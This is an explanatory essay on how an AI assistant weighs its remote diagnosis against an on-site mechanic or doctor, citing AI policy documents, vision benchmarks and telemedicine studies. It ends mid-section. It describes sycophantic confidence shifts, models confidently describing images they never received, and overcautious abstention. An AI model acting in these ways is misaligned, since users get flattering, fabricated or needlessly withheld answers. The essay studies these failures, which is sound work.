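# How an AI assistant should weigh its diagnosis from a photo or description against an expert on the spot

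## The disagreement, and what developers ask of their models

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can name a likely fault, injury or illness from a photo, a video or a few sentences of description. Often a professional is also on the scene, such as a mechanic with the truck on a lift or a doctor examining a swollen knee. When that person reaches a different conclusion, the assistant has to decide how confident to remain, what to suggest next and how to explain the disagreement to the user. The assistant may have learned from more textbooks than any mechanic or doctor, but it has not touched or measured anything and has seen only what someone chose to photograph or film.

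Such disagreements are probably common, at least in medicine. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in a hundred of them had a doctor's opinion that contradicted ChatGPT's, that would be more than 2.3 million people a week.

### The truck and the camshaft sensor

The motoring article *Man Gets AutoZone Car Code. Then He Tries To Skip The Mechanic* (Gatollari, March 2026) describes a repair-shop case with most of the elements of this disagreement. It retells a video by an auto technician who posts on TikTok as Basshead Mechanic. A customer's truck had warning lights flashing and barely moved when he pressed the accelerator. At AutoZone, a car-parts chain, he had heard of a potential problem with the camshaft sensor, which reports the camshaft's position to the engine's computer. He had also seen a list of other possible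 causes, so he asked ChatGPT, which named the sensor too.

The mechanic suggested a proper diagnosis before anyone bought parts, but the customer would not pay for one. He said that AutoZone had diagnosed the truck, that ChatGPT had confirmed the diagnosis, and that shops were always trying to scam people. So the shop fitted the sensor without guaranteeing that it would help. It didn't help, and the customer still owed the money.

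This is an anecdote from the mechanic's own re-enactment of an argument in which he turns out to be right, and nobody else has confirmed it. Viewers never learn what was wrong with the truck, and he gives no count to support his caption that AI is wrong "more often than not". Gatollari also mentions a test by the British repair service FixMyCar, in which a mechanic reviewed ChatGPT's answers about car faults and found none of them "inherently inaccurate or dangerous", though many of the repairs needed special tools.

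The story still helps to tell the parties apart. The truck's owner is the user. The mechanic is the on-site expert, a professional who is present and can examine, measure and test. ChatGPT is the assistant, and everything it knows about this truck comes from the owner. An assistant usually gets such information through the user's camera, but this owner seems to have given only a description, since Gatollari mentions no photo. Either way, the assistant has only the images, sound or description that the user selected, and it cannot touch, measure or examine anything itself.

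The expert's opinion also reaches the assistant through the user, who may leave out a good deal. At the end of the video, the customer asks ChatGPT how he can know whether he is being scammed. If an assistant receives only this question, it can tell that the customer suspects fraud but has no information about the mechanic's offer to test the truck before selling the part. A shop in a hurry to sell parts would have had little reason to make that offer. The mechanic also got ChatGPT's opinion secondhand, without whatever caveats came with it.

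The customer counted ChatGPT's answer as confirmation, but if he had typed in what AutoZone told him (the video doesn't show the question), ChatGPT's answer rested mostly on the same fault code as AutoZone's, so the two together were worth less than two independent opinions. The mechanic disputed how much anybody knew and never offered a rival diagnosis. He had little side information yet, meaning evidence that the on-site expert has and the assistant lacks, because the customer had refused the test that would have produced it. An assistant's advice can affect whether an expert gets to look at all, and here it apparently helped prevent the one step that might have settled the matter.

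### Stated confidence, calibration and sycophancy

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives with its answer, or words that express one, such as "probably" or "almost certainly". Suppose ChatGPT had told the owner there was a 55% chance that the sensor was at fault, a 25% chance of damaged wiring and a 20% chance of a slipped timing chain. The sensor would still be the best single guess, but by these estimates a new one would leave the truck broken in 45 cases out of 100. Seeing that number would give the owner a reason to pay for a test, which "it's the cam sensor" alone would not.

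Whether the 55% deserves any trust depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. The diagnosis of one truck can't show which is the case, since even a well-calibrated model should be wrong one time in five when it gives 80%. Calibration also differs from skill. A model that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless.

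An assistant's stated confidence can match its accuracy overall but be far too high when an on-site expert disagrees. In an invented example, an assistant makes 1,000 diagnoses at 80% confidence, and 800 are right. An on-site expert names a different diagnosis in 100 of these cases, and the assistant is right in only 30 of them. It is right in 770 of the other 900, or about 86%. A test of all 1,000 would find the 80% figure accurate, even though the assistant was right only 30% of the time when the expert disagreed. The same problem arises for any assistant if the on-site experts who disagree with it tend to have good grounds.

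Sycophancy is changing an answer to match what someone believes or wants, without new evidence. Suppose the assistant gives a 60% chance that the problem is damaged wiring and a 40% chance that it's the sensor. The owner replies that he is pretty sure it's the sensor and would like to get on with it, and the assistant raises the sensor to 75%, although he has reported nothing new about the truck. If he had reported that the wiring tested sound, the same increase might have been right. The size of a change doesn't show whether it was sycophantic, so researchers who measure sycophancy have to control what information the model receives.

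An expert's opinion is hard to classify under this definition. "My mechanic thinks it's the timing chain" contains no measurement, so a model that drops its own diagnosis in response could look sycophantic. But the mechanic may think so because he heard the engine rattle, which the assistant did not. His opinion would then be indirect evidence of the rattle, and the assistant would be wrong to ignore it.

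### Anthropic's constitution

Developers have published documents on how they want their models to behave, and several passages apply to a case like the truck's. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which the company released in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* asks for calibrated uncertainty, meaning that Claude should convey a belief with neither more nor less confidence than it has, and wants Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". It also condemns deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to placate someone or to stay out of an argument.

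That last point means that an assistant facing a mechanic's contrary opinion shouldn't just say that there are many possible causes and that the user should follow professional advice, even though this would rarely expose it to error. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". Their model is a friend who happens to have a doctor's or a lawyer's knowledge, who speaks frankly about your particular situation and knows when to send you to someone else.

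Claude's constitution gives another reason against automatic deference. If a developer trains Claude always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't help the user, Claude might learn more broadly that it is the kind of thing that puts covering itself ahead of looking after people. A rule of "always side with the person on the spot" seems open to the same objection, though the constitution's example is about emotional support, not trucks.

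The position on who decides is that users have a right to make decisions within their own lives. If someone wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way. In the repair shop, Claude would similarly tell the owner that the sensor is a gamble, then help him find the part if he still wants it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revises often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The truck's owner may well have supplied such a premise. AutoZone had told him of a potential problem, but he was treating it as a diagnosis by the time he reached the mechanic. An assistant that accepts that diagnosis without question will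 start its reasoning too confident in it.

The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need to exercise good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly address the situation. The update reorganizes the guidance around five values: serving what people actually intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). On sycophancy, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. An early 2025 version, quoted in The Decoder's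 *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, already said the assistant should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

How strongly such a rule binds depends on its level. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) sorted instructions into five, from root rules that nobody can override, through system, developer and user rules, down to guidelines, which a model may set aside on contextual cues alone. The topics at issue here sat at different levels in the 2025 Spec, as Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists them:

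| Topic | Level in 2025 | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice | Developer | The company building the app, but not its users |
| Sycophancy | User | The user too, by asking explicitly |
| Expressing uncertainty | Guideline | Anyone, even by implication |

The bottom row is the most worrying. A user who writes "just tell me which part to buy" has arguably waived the caveats, but is also the user who most needs to hear "55%". The rules' levels may have changed since. The October 2026 rewrite made honesty a core value and moved at least one rule, on controlling side effects, from root level to user level. Constantin reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

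Regulated advice is advice that the law reserves for licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers. A rule about it gives an assistant some reason for restraint when a physician disagrees with its diagnosis, but much less when a mechanic does, because in most places anyone may offer an opinion on a truck. Of the norms written with medicine in mind, therefore, only the general ones about honesty and respecting the user's choices also apply to the trades.

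OpenAI's October 2026 text covers those choices more fully than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage according to which a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help him think again, but it may not treat its forecast of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Mowshowitz puts this more bluntly, saying that the AI should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them be. For the truck, this leads to much the same result as Anthropic's text, although he sees the two documents as different in kind. He says OpenAI writes rules of action while Anthropic tries to describe a character, and he thinks the October rewrite, if anything, widened the contrast.

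Both companies present these texts as aims. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI, quoted by Constantin, admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Neither document is evidence of how an assistant would actually have answered the truck's owner.

### The case they leave open

In a slightly different version of the story, the mechanic has listened to the engine and says the timing chain has slipped. The owner reports this accurately to the assistant, which had previously thought there was a 70% chance that the sensor was at fault.

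The published norms already rule out several replies. The assistant may not stick with the sensor because the owner hopes for the cheaper repair, and it may not retreat into a list of everything that can go wrong with an engine. It should say that it has only his description to go on, and leave the decision to him. But neither company gives a rule for how the assistant should adjust its 70% estimate when the other party has seen more. One assistant might drop to 60% because the fault code points to the sensor and mechanics make mistakes, while another might drop to 30% because this mechanic has heard the engine and it has not. Both could say they were being honest about their uncertainty and had "good reason", a phrase that Askell and colleagues leave to Claude's judgment.

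The documents rank people by whose instructions count. Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's principals, whose instructions it should give weight to, from third parties, such as the mechanic, whose interests it should consider. OpenAI's 2025 text assigns no authority to quoted text or images, so the model does not have to follow instructions in a mechanic's opinion that the owner pastes into the chat. These rankings do not determine whose diagnosis is more likely to be true. The photo, for example, has no authority but may be the best evidence the assistant has.

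The gap is partly deliberate. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, and reserve firm rules for cases where errors would be very harmful, where individual judgment may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a fixed commitment. By that reasoning, a fixed rule would make more sense for failing brakes or chest pain than for a camshaft sensor. OpenAI does teach by worked examples, but Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new ones is that their answers are overdetermined, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. Those cases include a disagreement with someone who has examined the engine in person.

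The demand for calibration does narrow things down, however. Over many trucks like this one, 60% and 30% cannot both be right. If the sensor proves to be at fault in three such cases out of ten, then 30% was the right figure and 60% was overconfident, however well each assistant argued. Measuring how often the assistant is right when someone who has examined the thing disagrees would therefore fill part of what looks like a gap in the rules.

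## Working out what the camera or description leaves out

How much an assistant should trust its own diagnosis over a mechanic's or a doctor's depends partly on what that person could find out that the assistant couldn't. The assistant should first list the diagnoses that are still plausible and the observations that would distinguish between them. Then it should mark each observation as seen in the picture, reported by the user, or unavailable.

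An assistant needs to list the facts that would matter to its diagnosis before it looks at the photo. If it starts from a photo of a puddle, it will mostly list facts about the puddle and miss the hose that nobody photographed.

Marking an item as seen takes some care, because a picture can fail to show a fault that is there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds*, make this precise by considering every complete state of the world that fits the available images. A claim is true if it holds in all of those states, false if it holds in none, and otherwise undetermined. Suppose a photo shows two mugs on a table and a loudspeaker hiding part of the surface. There are at least two mugs, but the loudspeaker could be hiding another, so whether there are exactly two is undetermined. Another photo can only rule states out, and it may rule out none if it shows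 the same view, so five pictures of the same puddle are little more useful than one.

A photo rarely settles a diagnosis by this strict standard, but the standard shows which items are still open. The reason an item is unavailable also matters. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark about what is visible in photographs, has models choose the reason from a list. The item may be blocked from view, out of frame, too dark, too far away or too small to make out without magnification. The property may not be visual at all, or the question may lack context. A better photo can fix some of these problems, but no photo will show whether a hose feels loose.

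### A skin lesion and a leaking washing machine

Suppose a user photographs a brown spot on his forearm. The assistant thinks it is a melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole, but a dermatologist who has examined it calls it a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth. The assistant should also consider melanoma, since missing one could be fatal.

The photo shows the outline and the colors, but it shows the size only if a coin or a ruler lies next to the spot. The user may know whether the spot has changed since the spring, which counts as reported if he has mentioned it and as unavailable if he hasn't. Judging the surface mostly requires touch, because a keratosis often feels waxy or rough. The assistant also can't see the spot through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier that brings out patterns just below the surface. A biopsy would be more informative than any of these, but neither side has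 one yet.

So the dermatologist has at least two pieces of side information that bear on whether this is a nevus or a keratosis. Human doctors make the same mistake when they work from photos. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartphone-Based Patient-Initiated Store-and-Forward Teledermatology*, Stragyte, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026) had two dermatologists diagnose 83 patients from the patients' own smartphone photos and then see them in person. The most frequent correction was from nevus to seborrheic keratosis, which each doctor made in four cases.

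Suppose a user sends a photo of a puddle in front of a washing machine and writes only that the machine leaks. The assistant suspects the door seal, while a plumber in the kitchen blames the drain hose.

| Observation | What it helps to separate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle at the front | Door seal from hoses, weakly | Seen |
| Tear or grit in the door seal | Door seal from everything else | Unavailable: not in the photo |
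| Water appears while filling, washing or draining | Inlet hose, door seal, drain hose or pump | Unavailable until the user watches a cycle |
| Wet floor or wall behind the machine | Hoses from door seal | Unavailable: out of frame |
| Clean or soapy water | Inlet side from drain side | Unavailable until the user checks |
| Loose hose connection | Bad fitting from split hose | Unavailable: needs a hand |

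The assistant has seen only one of the six items, and it is the weakest evidence because water runs to the lowest part of the floor wherever it came from. A plumber who has pulled the machine out has probably checked two or three of the others. The user could also check several of the items himself in ten minutes, which isn't possible with the mole.

### What the user doesn't or can't pass on

A photo or description almost always leaves out some evidence that an expert on the spot can gather. A doctor presses on an abdomen to find where it hurts, a mechanic rocks a wheel to feel for play in the bearing, and an electrician may smell a burnt socket before seeing it. They also take readings with instruments such as a blood pressure cuff, a compression gauge or a voltmeter.

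A remote doctor may still not learn enough from video, even when someone beside the patient has medical instruments. In *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model* (Castillo-Rodenas, Solanas Bacardit and colleagues, 2026), a nurse stood beside each child with a digital camera, a digital stethoscope and a video otoscope for looking into the ears. This gave the remote pediatrician far more information than a phone user could. The same pediatrician then examined each of the 200 children in person. The video consultation had not been enough in 71 cases (35.5%). The most common reason, in 27 of those cases, was that the child needed a fuller physical examination. In 18, the pediatrician had trouble interpreting the stethoscope sounds, and in fewer cases the camera or otoscope images.

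Users' own pictures are often worse. Stragyte and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers judged patients' skin photos sufficient in quality in 62.2% of evaluations and useful for clinical decisions in 55.1%.

The choice of what to photograph also introduces a bias. A user who suspects the door seal will take three pictures of it, and each may show grime that seems to support his theory. The assistant shouldn't consider the drain hose a less likely cause just because no picture points to it, since nobody photographed it.

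Written questions leave things out as well. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with images from Korean online forums and paired each with a version that spelled out what the asker had left implicit. One user had taken out a hook and asked how to remove "this". The clearer version replaced "this" with a description of the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hanger. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the clearer ones. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. Searching the web helped GPT-5 less than the rewriting did.

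These gains probably understate the problem. GPT-5.1 wrote the clearer versions from the question, the picture and some web searches, and human annotators then corrected them, so they leave out most of what only the asker knew, such as the age of a machine or the noise it made last week. Part of the gain may even come from GPT-5.1 describing the picture for the model under test.

The user may also leave out parts of the expert's opinion, as happened with the truck. Suppose the plumber says that the drain hose has split near the bend, that she watched water come out of it while the machine drained, and that the pump might be leaking too. The user tells the assistant only that the plumber wants to sell him a new hose, omitting what she saw and her doubt about the pump. Choi and colleagues did not test retold expert opinions, so their figures give no direct estimate of how much is lost. To avoid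 adding to the loss, the assistant should record the plumber's verdict as reported and the state of the hose as unavailable. It should not assume that she found nothing because the user didn't mention a finding.

### Missing evidence and misreading

An assistant may be unsure because the photo or description lacks the evidence it needs, or because it reads that evidence badly. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's tendency to abstain can change with its recognition skills even when the evidence stays the same, so we can't tell from an abstention alone which problem caused it. A practical test is whether a careful expert could answer from the same picture. If she could, the model is reading the picture badly, and otherwise the evidence is missing.

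Doubt about reading a photo correctly and doubt about what the photo leaves out limit accuracy differently. Suppose there are 100 photos of moles, each with two candidate diagnoses, and everything visible in each photo makes one diagnosis 70% likely. A perfect reader who always names the likelier diagnosis will be right about 70 times. A model that misreads ten of the photos, and names the less likely diagnosis for those, will be right about 66 times, 63 from the photos it read correctly and 3 by luck. Better reading can recover those 4 cases. Getting the other 30 right requires touching the mole, using a dermoscope or doing a biopsy, so a model that gives 95% confidence on such photos is overconfident however well it reads them.

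More reasoning can therefore help only when a model has misread the photo or description. It may lead the model to re-examine a corner of the photo, or to detect that the drain hose was never in the frame. But it can't reveal what the hose feels like, and making the argument for the door seal longer and more detailed adds no evidence.

### How well models notice what is missing

Sometimes the assistant hasn't received the picture at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing medical image, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. More answers named a disease than said "normal"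 or gave no diagnosis, and melanoma was among the most common diagnoses. If a photo of a mole fails to upload, such a model could diagnose melanoma anyway and contradict a dermatologist who has examined the mole.

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real images and of absent ones, so the written reasoning didn't show that an image was missing either. They also found that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on standard image benchmarks when they got no images, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model has read the images.

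A wrong picture causes similar trouble. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the open model InternVL3-38B was shown an unrelated image and asked which structure a large mass was growing from. It named the pituitary gland.

Training can reduce how often models give answers the image doesn't support. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each training question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same type and a wrong image of a different type, and trained models to decline unless the image was the right one. Across ten open models, the rate of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right type, which for a phone user might be a photo of the mole next to the one they're asking about. The trained models also refused some valid images,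 between 3.5% and 25% of them in four training runs of one model.

The task is harder when the picture is real and only a part of the object is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released that year on 452 pairs of photos. In one photo of each pair, a part that the object needs to work, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, had been erased. The models had to report whether the part was visible. They were correct on 94–100% of the untouched photos but detected the absence in only 40–70% of the edited ones. GPT-6.1 Sol detected it in 46.9% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best, in 70.1%. Human annotators got 98%, so the evidence was in the picture and the models misread it. They probably reported what such objects usually have.

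This matters for repairs, where the fault is often something that has come off. In another version of the test, the models also received a note saying that an object detector hadn't found the part. When the note came after a first answer, it raised every model's score, by 6 to 30 points, but 44% to 85% of the wrong first answers stayed wrong. Luo and colleagues sent the note only when it was true, so the gain doesn't show that the models could tell a true note from a false one.

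Written reasoning didn't reliably fix the misreading either. On 179 pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, was right 65.9% of the time when it answered immediately and 62.6% when it reasoned first, averaged over edited and untouched photos. Telling the model that it was a careful visual inspector and should go step by step raised its detection of missing parts from 29.4% to 45.6% on the full set, but it also reported more parts missing that were there. Whether larger models behave the same way is an open question.

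Tripathi's VB tests whether models can tell what a photo does and doesn't show. It has 100 sets of items built around claims such as "the sign is readable". For each set, Tripathi retook the photo with one physical change, such as moving closer, and reworded the claim to reverse its meaning. Models could answer true, answer false, or abstain. GPT-5 abstained on 78 of the 300 scored items and was right on 85.1% of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on only 14 and was right on 80.4% of the rest. A careful person could answer all 300, so these abstentions were overcautious, and the scores don't show how well either model abstains when it should.

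The second photos matter more for an assistant that asks the user to move the camera. Among sets where a model had judged the first photo correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the changed photo correctly 65.9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 57.0% of the time. Both models often failed to recognize that what they needed had come into view. The photos all come from one university campus and the surrounding streets, and both models now have successors.

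Wang and colleagues tested the harder skill of judging how much a partial view supports. They rendered tabletops on which some objects hide others and wrote 5,000 questions about what can be established from the images. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general models, answered 37.4% correctly, partly because many questions required a complete set of answers. But the models also did badly when they only had to judge whether a claim was true, false or undetermined. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.8% on these questions and Qwen3.8-Max 46.4%, while random guessing would get about 33%. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 62.0% on these questions and 64.3% overall, though its overall score fell to 50.4% in rooms that weren't in its training data. So models can learn this skill, but the general models hadn't learned it from their training, at least for objects on tables.

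### What distance costs human experts

Studies comparing doctors' diagnoses from video or photos with in-person diagnoses show how much a skilled reader loses by not being there. The largest, *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* (Demaerschalk, Pines and colleagues, 2022), followed 2,393 Mayo Clinic patients who had a video visit for a new problem and then an in-person visit within 90 days. The two diagnoses matched in 86.9% of cases. In *Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care*, a randomized trial in rural Indian clinics, the remote and in-person diagnoses matched for 77 of 104 patients (74%).

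Agreement in the Mayo study varied widely between conditions. It was 96.0% in psychiatry and psychology, where most of the evidence comes from conversation, but only 64.7% for diseases of the ear, though that figure is based on few patients. Agreement was generally lower when the in-person doctor needed a physical examination, a neurological test or a tissue sample to confirm the diagnosis. It was also lower in primary care (81.3%) than in specialist care (88.4%). For cancers and other growths it was 96.8%, perhaps because many of those patients already had scans or biopsy results on file, which the doctor on the video call could read. An assistant might likewise learn more from a photo of a test report than from a photo of the body part.

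*Diagnostic accuracy of teledermatology for skin diseases* (Martyin, Meznerics and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 155 studies and found 76% agreement between remote and in-person diagnoses. For skin cancer, agreement was 67% without dermoscope images and 80% with them. *Insights, Advantages, and Barriers of Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology* also lists dermoscopy, better photos and access to the patient's medical history as ways to improve remote diagnosis.

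Distance accounts for only part of the 24% disagreement. In the same analysis by Martyin and colleagues, two dermatologists who both saw the patient in person agreed only 85% of the time. By that comparison, distance lowers agreement by about 9 points, though the 85% comes from a much smaller set of cases. The Mayo figure also reflects more than distance, because the in-person doctors saw their patients a median of four weeks later and had new test results.

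*Store-and-Forward Teledermatology for Assessing Skin Cancer in 2023* notes that many studies treat the in-person opinion as the correct answer when no tissue sample is available. Every disagreement then counts as the remote doctor's error, even when she was right. Any test of an AI assistant against an on-site expert has the same flaw if it uses the expert's opinion as the reference diagnosis.

In the closest human parallel to an assistant with a phone photo, Stragyte and colleagues had two dermatologists diagnose 83 patients from photos alone and then in person. After seeing the patients, one doctor changed the exact diagnosis in 20 cases and the other in 19, nearly a quarter each. Both had recognized the two melanomas from the photos, but both had missed the one carcinoma. They also agreed more often from the photos (96.4%) than in person (86.7%). The photos left out the same information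 for both doctors, so they tended to reach the same conclusions, including the wrong ones. Two AI assistants may agree about a photo for the same reason.

All these figures come from medicine, and the percentages won't transfer to boilers or trucks. The pattern behind them might, because it depends on how an expert confirms a diagnosis. If it does, a fault that a technician confirms by feel, with a pressure gauge or by taking off a panel would be more like an ear infection, and a camera would miss much of what matters. When the machine displays an error code for the fault, a photo of the display may give the assistant almost everything the technician has.

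## Judging how much the on-site expert's opinion is worth

Being on site and being skilled are different advantages, and an assistant has to estimate both before it can decide how much an expert's opinion should count. If a boiler's display shows the assistant almost everything the technician knows, the better diagnosis will probably come from whichever of them interprets the error code better. But if the technician has opened the casing and found a cracked valve, her diagnosis is probably better even if she is mediocre at interpreting codes.

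In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database-expert deserves deference because she has more evidence, while an analyst-expert deserves it because she is better at judging what the evidence supports. A mechanic who knows everything the assistant knows, has run her own tests and reasons competently is a database-expert, and the assistant can adopt her conclusion. An analyst-expert may have based her conclusion on too few facts, so it is more useful to ask what she would conclude from the fuller evidence.

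Suppose the assistant gives a 70% chance that the truck's camshaft sensor is at fault, and the mechanic then measures the sensor's signal and finds it normal. The 70% is now out of date, even if the reasoning behind it was good. The owner can still benefit from the assistant's skill by telling it the result and asking again.

An assistant on a phone is usually an analyst-expert at best, but it sometimes has evidence the person on the spot lacks, such as a photo of a rash taken the week before, when the rash was worse, or a list of medicines the patient forgot to mention to the doctor.

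### How well AI reasons when someone supplies the findings

On October 22, 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. It chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that best separate them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the costs, and one checks the panel's work.

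The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient, after which the diagnostician can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it. If the published case has nothing on a requested test, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. In the 2025 version, physicians worked through cases by text chat with the same Gatekeeper.

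MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

MAI-DxO and the physicians could get the same findings by asking, so the gap between them reflects skill at choosing questions and interpreting the answers. This is good evidence that MAI-DxO is better than a general physician at analyzing such cases. It may not be better than the specialists who would normally handle them, since the study compared it only with individual generalists.

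The test also removed the physicians' advantage of being with the patient. None of them saw, heard or touched a patient, and they read the examination findings as written descriptions. MAI-DxO could order a CT scan and get the result at once, which put it in a much stronger position than an assistant with a user's photo.

The 2025 results suggest how much those findings mattered. Models without the panel were right in 30–50% of cases with minimal testing and in 70–79% with extensive testing, though part of the difference is due to model ability, because the stronger models ordered more tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, the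 simulated patient admitted swallowing it, and MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

Nori and colleagues point out that none of their difficult cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless condition, so the cases can't be used to measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that isn't there. A phone assistant would need to recognize when nothing is wrong, because many users will ask it about harmless moles and noisy engines that work fine.

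### Testing whether an expert has side information

An expert who makes worse decisions than an algorithm may still know something useful that the algorithm's data leave out. The MIT and Yale study *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) develops a test for whether an expert has such knowledge.

Suppose 100 truck owners send an assistant the same fault code and the same description. The assistant can't tell the trucks apart, so it should give each the same estimate. If the sensor is at fault in 60 of them, the best estimate is 60%. A mechanic then looks at all 100 trucks and blames the sensor in 50 of them. If the sensor is at fault in 30 of those 50 and in 30 of the others, her opinion adds nothing to the assistant's estimate. If it is at fault in 45 of the trucks where she blamed it and in only 15 of the others, she must be using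 something that the code and the description leave out.

Alur and colleagues also prove how much such an opinion is worth, using the covariance between the expert's verdict and the truth among cases that look the same to the algorithm. In the example, the mechanic correctly blames the sensor in 45% of the trucks. If her verdicts were unrelated to the truth, the figure would be 30% (50% × 60%), so the covariance is 0.15. Using her verdicts then lowers the average squared error of the estimates by at least four times the square of the covariance, or 0.09 here. Saying 60% for every truck gives an average squared error of 0.24. Saying 90% when she blames the sensor and 30% when she doesn't gives 0.15, which is 0.09 lower.

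Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms at three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. An emergency physician had to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk, estimates the danger from nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

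By that standard the physicians did rather badly. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. They were cautious, and admitted 99% of the patients who had a bad outcome. But a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have included 97% of those patients and been right 66% of the time.

Yet at most scores, patients the physicians admitted were more likely to have a bad outcome than patients with the same score whom they sent home. The physicians' decisions also added information beyond what a broad class of simple algorithms could extract from the same nine facts. So the physicians had noticed something relevant that the score left out, even though the score was the better guide to whom to admit.

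This result is an average across patients, and the study couldn't show which of them had benefited from a physician's judgment. The researchers sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, but most groups had only a handful of people, which was too few to tell. The study is a reason for an assistant to give physicians' opinions some weight in general, but not to infer that a particular physician noticed something about a particular patient.

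The extra information also may not have come from the bedside. The nine facts don't include a patient's age or medicines, which a physician might have used. A user could type both into a chat, so an assistant that asked for them might close part of the gap. Anyone with enough repair records could run the same test on mechanics, using the fault code, the mechanic's diagnosis and the repair that finally fixed the truck.

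### When AI and doctors disagreed in real visits

At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic, an AI system questions patients by chat before a physician sees them by video. The system asks about 25 questions in five minutes, reads the medical record, and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, April 2025) compared these suggestions with the physicians' final decisions. The physicians could scroll down to see the AI's advice, but nobody knows how often they did.

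In 262 of 461 visits, the AI and the physician agreed on everything. In the other 199, they differed on at least one point, such as the diagnosis, a dose or a laboratory test. At least two experienced physicians reviewed each of the 199, along with a sample of the agreements. They read the patient's chat answers and a transcript of the video visit, then rated each side's advice on a four-point scale from optimal to potentially harmful. A third reviewer joined if their ratings of either side differed by more than one level. This happened in 114 of the 199 disagreements, so the right answer was often unclear.

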